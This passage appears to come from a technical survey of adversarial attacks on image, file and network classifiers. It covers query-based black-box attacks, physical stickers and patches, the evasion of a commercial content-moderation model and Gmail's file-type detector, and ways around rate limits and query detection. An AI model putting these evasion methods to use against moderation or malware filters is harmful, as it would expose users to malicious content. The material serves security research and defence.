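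Transfer also depends on how the target was trained. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained in the same way. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that they transfer less well between defended networks than between undefended ones. A public model with ordinary training is therefore probably a poor surrogate for an adversarially trained target.

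### When the surrogate does not match the target

Many transfer experiments train the surrogate and the target on the same data, which a real attacker often cannot do. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem when they tried to test the commercial services of large technology companies and did not know what to train a surrogate on. They then measured how well attacks transfer when the two models differ in data source, architecture, or class balance.

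The researchers used three tasks with two classes each: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which made 72 models. They then tested seven standard attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring, between every pair of models for the same task, in 12,960 tests in total.

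Architecture mattered most, and the attacks worked much better when both models had the same one, even if the data came from different search engines. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as "almost unsuccessful" when the architectures differed, which includes the case where all three conditions differed. The researchers allowed large changes to the pictures. They tried limits of up to 0.3 per colour value, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and kept the strongest setting that left the picture similar enough to the original on an automatic measure.

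Simple edits sometimes did better than the gradient attacks, mostly when the architectures differed. Of the 336 comparisons for each task, they did better in 79 for bikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. The most effective edit was a black square placed at random near the middle of the picture. Like the random lines of Gilmer and colleagues, it needs no surrogate.

When the target was trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, attackers could easily make it misclassify the rare class as the common one, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Causing the opposite error was very hard. This is a problem for malware and spam detectors, because their training data often contain far more harmless examples than malicious ones, and attackers want malicious examples to be classified as harmless.

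The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve mismatched sources, so the comparison does not show how much a mismatch weakens an attack.

These results are much worse for the attacker than the 78.5% in *BlackboxBench*, but the tests were different. Six of the seven standard attacks in the DUMB study were not designed to transfer, and the exception, TI-FGSM, did best in most cases. Each attack used a single surrogate, and the classifiers had only two classes, so the attacker had only one wrong answer to aim for. Together, the results suggest that a basic attack on one surrogate is likely to fail against an unfamiliar architecture, while an attack designed to transfer and built on several surrogates may well succeed. *Deepfake detectors are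 DUMB* (2026) extends this kind of test to adversarially trained detectors of faked images.

Making a surrogate also takes work. For each of their six datasets, Alecci and colleagues collected about 14,000 pictures, checked them by hand, and removed about 1,850. A real attacker would not know how well the result matched the target.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate its gradient by finite differences. To find out how the loss depends on one colour value, they raise that value by a small amount h, query the target, lower it by h, and query again:

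∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ ( J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a picture-sized list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This takes two queries per value, so a CIFAR-10 picture with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values needs 6,144 queries for one gradient. The cost rises in proportion to the number of values:

| Picture | Values | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 1,568 |
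| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| 200 by 200, colour | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 299 by 299, colour | 268,203 | 536,406 |

A one-sided version compares each raised value with the unaltered picture and takes about half as many queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a total of 120,001 queries for the 200-by-200 picture. The estimate is less accurate, and large pictures still require far too many queries.

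An attacker who sees only the class probabilities can still use a logit-based loss. The logarithm of a class's probability equals its logit minus a number that is the same for every class, so subtracting one logarithm from another gives the gap between the two logits.

Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used estimated gradients to run FGSM and a multi-step attack much like PGD. The 2018 version, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, reports that ten steps against a CIFAR-10 network took 61,440 queries per image. The attack succeeded every time at a perturbation budget of 8/255, as it did with true gradients.

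The researchers then reduced the number of queries to 7,680 by changing eight randomly chosen values together and measuring their average effect. The attack still succeeded 99% of the time. With only one step, grouping reduced success from 86% to 67%. Grouping probably does less harm over ten steps because the attacker draws new groups at each step, so the errors partly cancel.

Random directions remove the need to measure every value or group. The attacker picks a list u of random numbers, one for each colour value, and uses two queries to measure how fast the loss rises in that direction. Multiplying this slope by u gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over q directions improves it:

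∇J ≈ (1/q) · Σₖ [ ( J(x + h·uₖ) − J(x − h·uₖ) ) / 2h ] · uₖ

*AutoZOOM* (2018) uses an average of this kind instead of estimating the gradient value by value. By a rough calculation, a CIFAR-10 estimate from 50 directions takes 100 queries, and a short step along it raises the loss by about 13% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But this estimate takes only 1.6% as many queries as the full one, so the attacker makes about eight times as much progress per query.

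The attacker can choose how many directions to use per step. Bhagoji and colleagues also tested SPSA, which uses one random direction and two queries per step and takes thousands of steps. It succeeded on 88% of CIFAR-10 pictures with 7,680 queries, as many as the grouped attack used.

### Random search

An attacker with scores can also do without gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, presented a method that makes a random change and keeps it if it helps. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

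1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, pick up or down at random and set the square's values to the original plus or minus ε.
3. Query the target. If the correct class's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, keep the change, and otherwise undo it.
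4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the target's answer is wrong.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. Squares suit image networks because the first layer usually applies small square filters, and a square contains more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Against an ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average when it used squares with one shift per colour channel, compared with 401 when it scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and shifted each colour value independently.

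Half of the successful attacks on that network took 11 queries or fewer. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half of the pictures.

Random search is also useful to testers who have the weights, because gradient masking does not affect it. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD with 100 restarts left an apparent robust accuracy of 36.0% under an L2 budget of 2.5. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

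### Attacks that see only the label

When the target returns only a label, a small change to a correctly classified picture usually doesn't change that label, so the attacker learns nothing. In a decision-based attack, the attacker therefore starts with a picture that the target already misclassifies and tries to make it look like the original.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from random noise, or from a picture of the desired class if the attack is targeted. At each step, the attacker moves a little in a random sideways direction and then slightly towards the original, and keeps the new picture if the model's answer is still wrong. The attacker also adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them leave the answer wrong, which keeps the search close to the boundary between right and wrong answers.

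The attack eventually found changes about as small as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50. Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker can stop much sooner if they do not need the smallest possible change. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, a person would have seen only a cat in the picture, but the network still classified it as a dalmatian.

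Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got more out of each answer. Their attack repeats these steps:

1. Use binary search between the misclassified picture and the original to find a point very close to the boundary.
2. Add many small random changes u to that point, one at a time, and record +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right.
3. Multiply each change by its +1 or −1 and average the results to estimate the gradient direction.
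4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the answer is wrong, and return to the first step.

HopSkipJump's second step works only near the boundary, because elsewhere the model would give the same answer to every random change and the average would not indicate a direction. The Boundary Attack discards moves that restore the correct answer, whereas HopSkipJump uses them to estimate the direction. HopSkipJump tests 100 random changes in the first round and more in later rounds.

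Targeted attacks are harder here as well. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, the median L2 distance from the original image was 0.84 for untargeted HopSkipJump and 10.95 for the targeted version. Targeted attacks can also take many queries when the attacker sees the model's scores. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers that used substitute models or estimated each value separately took millions of queries.

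A surrogate can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, cut queries for targeted attacks by up to a factor of about 1,000, but found that saving queries tends to make an attack less effective. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that such comparisons leave out the computation needed to train the surrogate, which is considerable for ImageNet. This objection is weaker if the attacker can download a suitable model.

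### How many queries the main attacks need

The table covers untargeted attacks on networks with ordinary training. Budgets are L∞ distances, in levels out of 255.

| Attack | Answer used | Target | Budget | Queries per picture | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, 10 steps | Scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 8 | 61,440 | 100% |
| Finite differences in groups of 8 | Scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 8 | 7,680 | 99% |
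| SPSA | Scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 8 | 7,680 | 88% |
| Square Attack | Scores | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 12.8 | 73 on average | 100% |
| Square Attack | Scores | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 12.8 | 197 on average | 99.7% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 20,000 | About 70% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1,000 | About 70% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 1,000 | 50% |
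| HopSkipJump | Label | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.8 | 20,000 | 50% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises L2 distance rather than the largest single change. The averages for Square Attack include only the pictures on which it succeeded.

The ImageNet rows give a rough idea of how many more queries an attacker needs when the scores are hidden. With scores, an attacker needed a median of 11 queries when changes were limited to 12.8 levels. With labels only, half of the pictures still needed changes of more than 14.5 levels after 1,000 queries. Hiding the scores seems to have raised the number of queries about a hundredfold, although the two groups used different test pictures.

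### Attacks on a commercial service in 2017

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the grouped finite-difference attack on Clarifai, a company that offered image classification over the internet. Its models, including one that detected "not safe for work" pictures and another for content moderation, returned a confidence for each category. The attack succeeded against the "not safe for work" model on 20 of 21 pictures, taking about 200 queries and a minute per picture.

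Their published example shows a syringe and a white drug. The moderation model first labelled the picture "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries and changes of up to 16 levels, it labelled the picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still see the drug.

Brendel and colleagues attacked two other Clarifai models, for brands and celebrities, using only the labels they returned. The models were harder to fool than standard ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

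These experiments showed that private weights did not protect a commercial classifier in 2017. The success rates are weak evidence about services in 2026, because the experiments are old and the researchers chose the pictures themselves. Zini and colleagues tested their more recent encoder attack only on open models, so it does not establish how vulnerable current services are either.

### Limiting the number of queries

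Rate limits usually don't slow an attacker down much. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, an attack with 1,000 queries takes 33 seconds and one with 20,000 takes 11 minutes. The limit becomes seriously inconvenient only for attacks like the full Boundary Attack, whose 1.2 million queries take 11 hours.

A limit on the total number of attempts is stronger, particularly if the operator closes accounts that submit forbidden material. But it would have to be very low to stop Square Attack, which needs a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50. The attacker may also have several accounts or make most of the queries elsewhere. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that many companies use models from the same provider. An attacker can open an account with that provider, develop an adversarial example there, and then use it against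 another customer, who sees only the final image.

### Hiding or blurring the scores

Finite differences rely on very small changes in the scores, so an operator can disrupt them by rounding the scores. In the linear scorer from the previous section, a query with one value raised by one level and a query with that value lowered by one level have scores that differ by only about 0.00008. If the operator rounds scores to two decimal places, both queries will almost always return the same number, and the estimated gradient will be zero.

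When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of undefended models, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time. However, they kept the attack settings the same. An attacker who knew about the rounding could make larger test changes to the input, or use a decision-based attack, which ignores the scores.

The defender can also add random noise to the scores, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would be more than 100 times as large as the difference in the linear example. The attacker can respond by making larger changes or averaging repeated queries, so noise makes the attack harder but not impossible. Noise and rounding also make the scores less useful to honest customers.

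An attacker who can't see a model's scores can still use HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that labels can be enough for files as well as pictures. Earlier researchers had used scores to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, and had suggested that hiding the scores would stop the attack. Dang and colleagues used only accept and reject answers and still evaded two research detectors with all 500 of their malicious files.

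Their method computes its own score. The attacker alters a file in random steps and counts the steps before the detector accepts it and the steps before it stops being malicious. If the detector accepts the file after three steps and the file stays malicious until the fifth, the version at step three is a successful attack. If acceptance comes too late, the gap between the two counts measures how close the attempt came, and the attacker continues from the most promising files. The attacker also needs a way to check that a file still works, and each check took about 45 seconds.

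### Detecting similar queries

Query-based attacks send the target many slightly different versions of one picture. Chen and colleagues note that an operator could treat a burst of similar queries as a sign of fraud. The operator would record recent pictures, compare each new one with them, and block accounts that send too many near-copies. This defense would threaten every query-based attack described above, because even Square Attack repeatedly alters the same picture.

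An attacker can get around such a detector in at least two ways. One is to develop the example on a surrogate and send the target only the finished picture, so there is no series of near-copies to find. Another is to spread the queries over many pictures. *You Only Query Once* (2021) looks for a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors on many pictures, and allows at most two queries for each picture. The attacker adds the current perturbation and a random direction to a batch of different pictures, then averages the losses to decide how to improve the perturbation.

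Limiting the attacker to two queries per picture makes the attack harder, because the gradient estimates are noisy and the same perturbation has to work on many pictures instead of being tailored to each one. Obeying this limit is still easier than evading a real detector, which might check for the repeated perturbation as well as for repeated pictures.

Honest users also send similar pictures. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so the pirate-stream detector described earlier would receive many near-copies even if nobody were attacking it. Its operator would have to set the threshold for flagging similar queries high enough to let that traffic through, and an attacker who stays below it can continue at a slower pace.

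## Attacks on physical objects, files and network traffic

The attacks described so far assume that the classifier receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. An attacker who holds a printed picture up to a camera cannot ensure this, because the printer, the lighting and the lens all change the colour values. With malicious files or network packets, the attacker controls every byte but can only make changes that leave the file or the attack working.

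### Why an attack can fail on paper

Many attacks rely on fine patterns. Suppose an attack raises one column of pixels by 8 levels, lowers the next by 8, and so on across the picture. A slightly blurred photograph of the picture averages neighbouring columns, so the changes cancel out. If the camera is off by the width of one column, the changes remain, but each increase lands where the attacker wanted a decrease. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a change of one or two levels.

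A file parser, the part of a program that reads a file's structure, passes the attacker's bytes on unchanged but may reject the whole file if one of them breaks that structure.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how many adversarial examples survive printing. They attacked Inception v3 using its weights, printed the altered pictures, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the photos automatically. They took the photos by hand in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page, and did nothing to help the attacks survive. Their "destruction rate" is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly again once photographed. These are the results for changes of up to 16 levels, with about 100 randomly chosen pictures per attack:

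| Attack | Accuracy on digital pictures | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps, untargeted | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photos of unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%. The strongest digital attack was the least effective after printing, probably because multi-step attacks find subtler patterns that are easier to destroy. Smaller changes also survived less well, and the destruction rate for FGSM was 61.1% with changes of 2 levels.

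Kurakin and colleagues found that their targeted attack failed more often when they kept only pictures that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate rose from 72.2% to 87.5%.

They also tested individual distortions on a computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the untargeted examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% of the examples from multi-step attacks.

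### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can prepare for these distortions by including them in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for the picture x′ that maximises

E [ log P( target class | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ], with t drawn at random from T.

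Here t is one distortion, such as a rotation with added noise, and T is the range of distortions the attacker expects. E is the average over that range. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the distortion. The second penalises visible differences from the original x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The distance d uses a colour scale designed to match human perception.

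The attacker can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it. At every step, they draw a new sample of distortions, apply each one to the current picture, compute a gradient through each, and average the gradients. Changes that help from one angle but hurt from another mostly cancel out, leaving changes that help from most angles.

For solid objects, the distortion includes drawing the object from a random viewpoint, and the attacker alters the colours of its surface. Athalye and colleagues sampled these ranges, with colour values running from 0 to 1:

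| Distortion | Flat pictures | 3D-printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Up to 22.5° either way | Any |
| Size or distance | Scaled by 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance of 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Brightness | Up to 0.05 added or removed | Up to 0.15 added or removed, and multiplied by 0.5 to 2 |
| Colour error in each channel | None | Up to 0.15 added or removed, and multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Random noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

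In simulation, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 1,000 flat adversarial images under 96.4% of distortions on average, and to 200 solid objects from 83.4% of viewpoints. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photos of each. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photos and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. The physical test covered only two objects, and the researchers had access to the network's weights.

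The extra computation is considerable but manageable. Each step for a solid object used 40 viewpoints, so it took 40 pairs of forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Rendering new viewpoints was slow, so the researchers reused up to 32 of the 40 from the previous step. They also ran the search with four values of λ for each example, which multiplied the work again.

A graphics card can process the 40 views together, so they take less than 40 times as long as one view. At the speeds Cinà and colleagues measured, 1,000 steps with 40 views would take about 90 seconds plus rendering time, roughly nine times as long as with one view.

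Choosing the range of distortions is harder, because a wider range requires larger and more visible changes, but an attack made with EOT may fail under conditions outside the range.

### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to real road signs. They averaged over photographs of a sign taken from different positions and in different light, and over computer-made distortions. They confined the changes to patches on the sign that looked like graffiti or abstract art, and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The penalty for each colour is the product of the colour's distances from all the printable colours, so it is zero if the colour matches any of them.

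The researchers attacked two small classifiers they had built themselves, one trained mainly on American signs and the other on German ones. They tried to make the classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign of 45 or 80. In the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). They tested angles of up to 60° at 5 feet, 30° at 10 feet and 15° at 15 and 20 feet, but only head-on views from further away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

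| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success from 15 positions | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 67% | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, four of them at 5 feet, and every altered sign in the table still fooled the classifier at 40 feet, so distance was not the main obstacle.

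These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get against a real car, because the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign was positioned as the attack expected. With rougher, partly random crops, the abstract stickers produced the chosen speed limit only 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They still caused some wrong answer 90% of the time on the American classifier and 100% on the German one.

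A car uses a detector to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a 2017 reply to the sticker experiments, found that the detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes this finding as the latest turn in a dispute that began after Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, when other researchers claimed that physical attacks do not survive realistic changes of view. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to attack a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, so that the attacker does not have to touch the sign.

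### Patches that work in any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that an attacker can place next to almost anything, whereas a road-sign sticker is made for one kind of sign. They used a version of EOT that averages over many photographs and over the patch's position, size and rotation. The patch completely replaces part of the picture, so its pixels can change by any amount.

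In one demonstration, the VGG16 network classified a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After researchers placed a printed patch beside the banana, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers suggest that the patch works because each image gets only one label, so the network has to pick the most prominent item. The patch was much more effective at producing the "toaster" label than a picture of a real toaster.

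The printed version worked best within 20° of upright. The researchers had designed it using the weights of five networks, including VGG16. It had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

Brown and colleagues point out that one person can design a patch and share it online for others to print. Only the designer then needs much expertise. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames, but had to make each pair for a particular wearer.

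### Complete driving systems

Fooling a detector in one frame may not change how a car drives, because the car also tracks objects over time and plans its route. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks on simulated or complete driving pipelines in a closed loop, in which the car's movements affect what its camera records next. None caused effects such as collisions or traffic violations, but attacks designed with the whole system in mind were much more successful.

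*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites patches on the road that made automated lane-centring systems steer out of their lane before a driver could react.

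In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) recreated three published methods for hiding signs, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, using two public detectors as surrogates. They tested the attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. This gave 30 combinations of method, surrogate, car and type of sign the car could read, and they tested each three times. The car missed the sign every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car model, and displayed it correctly every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

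Wang and colleagues think that memory explains part of this gap. Three of the four cars stored a sign after their cameras viewed it for one second, and kept it for at least a minute after the researchers hid it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding the sign throughout. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a fake sign, because the attack has to work only once. With an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, it has a 65% chance of succeeding.

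But memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models is also a likely cause.

The tests were also unusually hard for the attacker, because the cars approached from about 50 metres away at 5 mph. That takes 22 seconds, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cameras had much longer to recognise each sign. A sticker designed on a research model will still probably fail against a car chosen at random, but some products are reliably vulnerable, and an attacker who can borrow one of those cars can find out that it is vulnerable.

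### Changing a file without breaking it

A feature-space attack changes the numbers that go into the classifier, while a problem-space attack changes the file or network traffic from which software computes those numbers. A feature-space attack can give a packet a negative length, which no real packet can have. Even when the numbers are possible, the attacker has to find a working file that produces them, and editing one part of a file may change several of the numbers at once.

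A malicious file must still open and do its harm after the changes, but it does not have to look like the original. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, note that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful to an attacker as one with 10, if it still works. They count altered bytes mainly to compare attacks and defences.

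They attacked Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Gmail used it to help send each attachment to a malware scanner that specialises in that type of file. If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the malware. In their threat model, the attacker already has a working malicious file and wants Gmail to deliver it. The attacker knows Magika's weights, because Google had published the model and was using the same weights in Gmail, but does not need to know anything about the specialised scanners.

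Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, however large the file is. The table gives the share of files that it misidentified:

| Attacker's knowledge | Bytes changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights, without checking that the file still works | 5 | 90% |
| Exact weights, changing only bytes that leave the file format intact | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate, after researchers retrained the target from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
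| 512 surrogates, against the final defence | 50 | 20% |

Preserving the format therefore required changing more bytes but did not stop the attack. For the second row, the researchers tested seven common file types, including PDFs, Office documents and programs, and succeeded on every file when they made more changes.

They also tested the complete Gmail system, with permission and using only their own accounts, and Gmail delivered an altered malicious PDF. This result is important because it shows that an attack on one component can defeat a whole production system. But it was a single demonstration with a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and the researchers had to remove the file extension because Gmail also used it to choose a scanner. Some recipients would have trouble opening a file without an extension or would be suspicious of it.

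Keeping the weights secret was not enough to protect Magika, because an attacker who trained more surrogates could come close to the original success rate. Nasr and colleagues also tried changing which bytes the model reads, but attacks using large groups of surrogates still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They did not pursue adversarial training, partly because it made the model less accurate on ordinary files.

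Their final defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has many more. Changing one byte then changes the network's input in a way that depends on the key, so an attack designed with other keys transfers badly. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

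An attacker could still succeed with the key and weights, or by sending the system very large numbers of test files, since even random changes cause errors if there are enough of them. The defence mainly removes the advantage that attackers gained from the public copy of Magika.

### The dispute over intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic and warns staff about likely attacks. Detectors that use machine learning often summarise each connection using features such as its duration, the number of packets and the time between them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that adversarial examples are not a practical way to evade these detectors.

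They argue in part that an outsider does not know which features the detector uses and cannot see its alerts, so cannot use query-based attacks. An intruder with enough control to read the alerts could try different changes until one worked, without computing gradients.

The features also depend on one another. For example, an attacker cannot make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Some features describe the target's replies, which the attacker does not control. Edits may also stop the attack from working, since computers discard packets with faulty headers, and an altered malicious database command may no longer do anything.

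Finally, operators may retrain their detectors often. elShehaby and Matrawy tested the effect of retraining on three kinds of model, using traffic recorded in 2018. They gave the attacker full access to the model and its features. The attacks greatly reduced accuracy on the first day, but when the researchers retrained the models and attacked them using gradients from the day before, accuracy was above 90% again.

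The retraining result is the least convincing part of the case. An attack based on an earlier version of the model is a transfer attack with a single surrogate, and the tests used FGSM and two multi-step attacks that were not designed to transfer. Nasr and colleagues also found that retraining Magika greatly reduced attack success, but using additional surrogates recovered most of the loss. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that retraining can make a detector vulnerable to inputs it previously handled correctly.

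Their review also describes three attacks that change real traffic without access to the detector's weights:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding added to packets (2024) | Control of an infected machine | Can make malicious traffic easier to detect |
| Changes guided by signs such as response times (2025) | Long-term access to the network | The signs are unreliable, and collecting them risks discovery |
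| Transfer from a surrogate trained on recorded traffic (2023) | Half of the target's training data | An outsider is very unlikely to have this |

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), the same researchers also cite the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. This is weak support for their view, because a successful evasion might go unnoticed.

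That paper also recommends small networks with few features, which resisted attacks better in tests of about 2,200 configurations. However, it attributes part of this advantage to gradient masking, so a different attack might work better against them.

There is a strong case that outsiders can't use the gradient attacks common in research, but a much weaker one that they can't evade classifiers at all. Padding packets at random requires no knowledge of the model and may sometimes work. The argument that outsiders lack access to the model also depends on operators keeping their models private, which Google had not done with Magika.

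### The added effort

Most of the equipment for these attacks is cheap, and the obstacle is more often access, testing or specialist knowledge. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, rate sticker attacks on vehicles as only moderately feasible because the attacker has to get close. The table lists the extra work each kind of attack takes compared with a digital one.

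| Domain | Equipment | Trials | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pictures | Office printer | Several prints, since many fail | Little beyond a basic gradient attack |
| 3D objects | Commercial colour 3D printing | Mostly simulated, with 40 views per step | 3D rendering, lighting and printing errors |
| Road signs | Printer, camera and a car for field tests | Photos of the sign from many positions, then test drives | Printable colours and where to put the stickers |
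| Patches | Colour printer | Few for someone using a finished patch | EOT for the designer, almost none for later users |
| Commercial cars | A car of the same model and a safe test site | 90 drives past altered signs in the study by Wang and colleagues | Recreating attacks whose code is not public |
| Files | A computer, or enough computing power to train hundreds of surrogates | Checks that each altered file still works | File formats, in addition to writing malware |
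| Network traffic | Control of a machine that sends the traffic | Hard to run, because the attacker gets no direct feedback | Network protocols and the features a detector is likely to use |

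## Adversarial training and what it costs the defender

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters pictures to fool the network throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually makes the network less accurate on unaltered pictures.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget:

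min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over pictures x and their correct classes y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 99% to a picture's correct class, but only 1% after the worst permitted change to the picture. The loss is 0.01 before the change and 4.6 after it. Ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct on this picture, while adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss of 4.6.

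To reduce the worst-case loss, the defender can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies holding it fixed for the step. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for deep networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily anyway.

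If the defender knew the highest loss that any permitted change to a picture could cause, and that loss was low enough, this would prove that no permitted change could fool the network on that picture. PGD finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so a low loss in training is evidence of robustness, not proof.

### The training loop

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels out of 255 and trained as follows:

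1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD, each changing every colour value by 2 levels.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using their original, correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
5. Move on to the next batch. When a picture comes round again, attack it afresh, because the network has changed.

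They did not restart PGD within a batch, since each picture gets a new random start every time it comes round.

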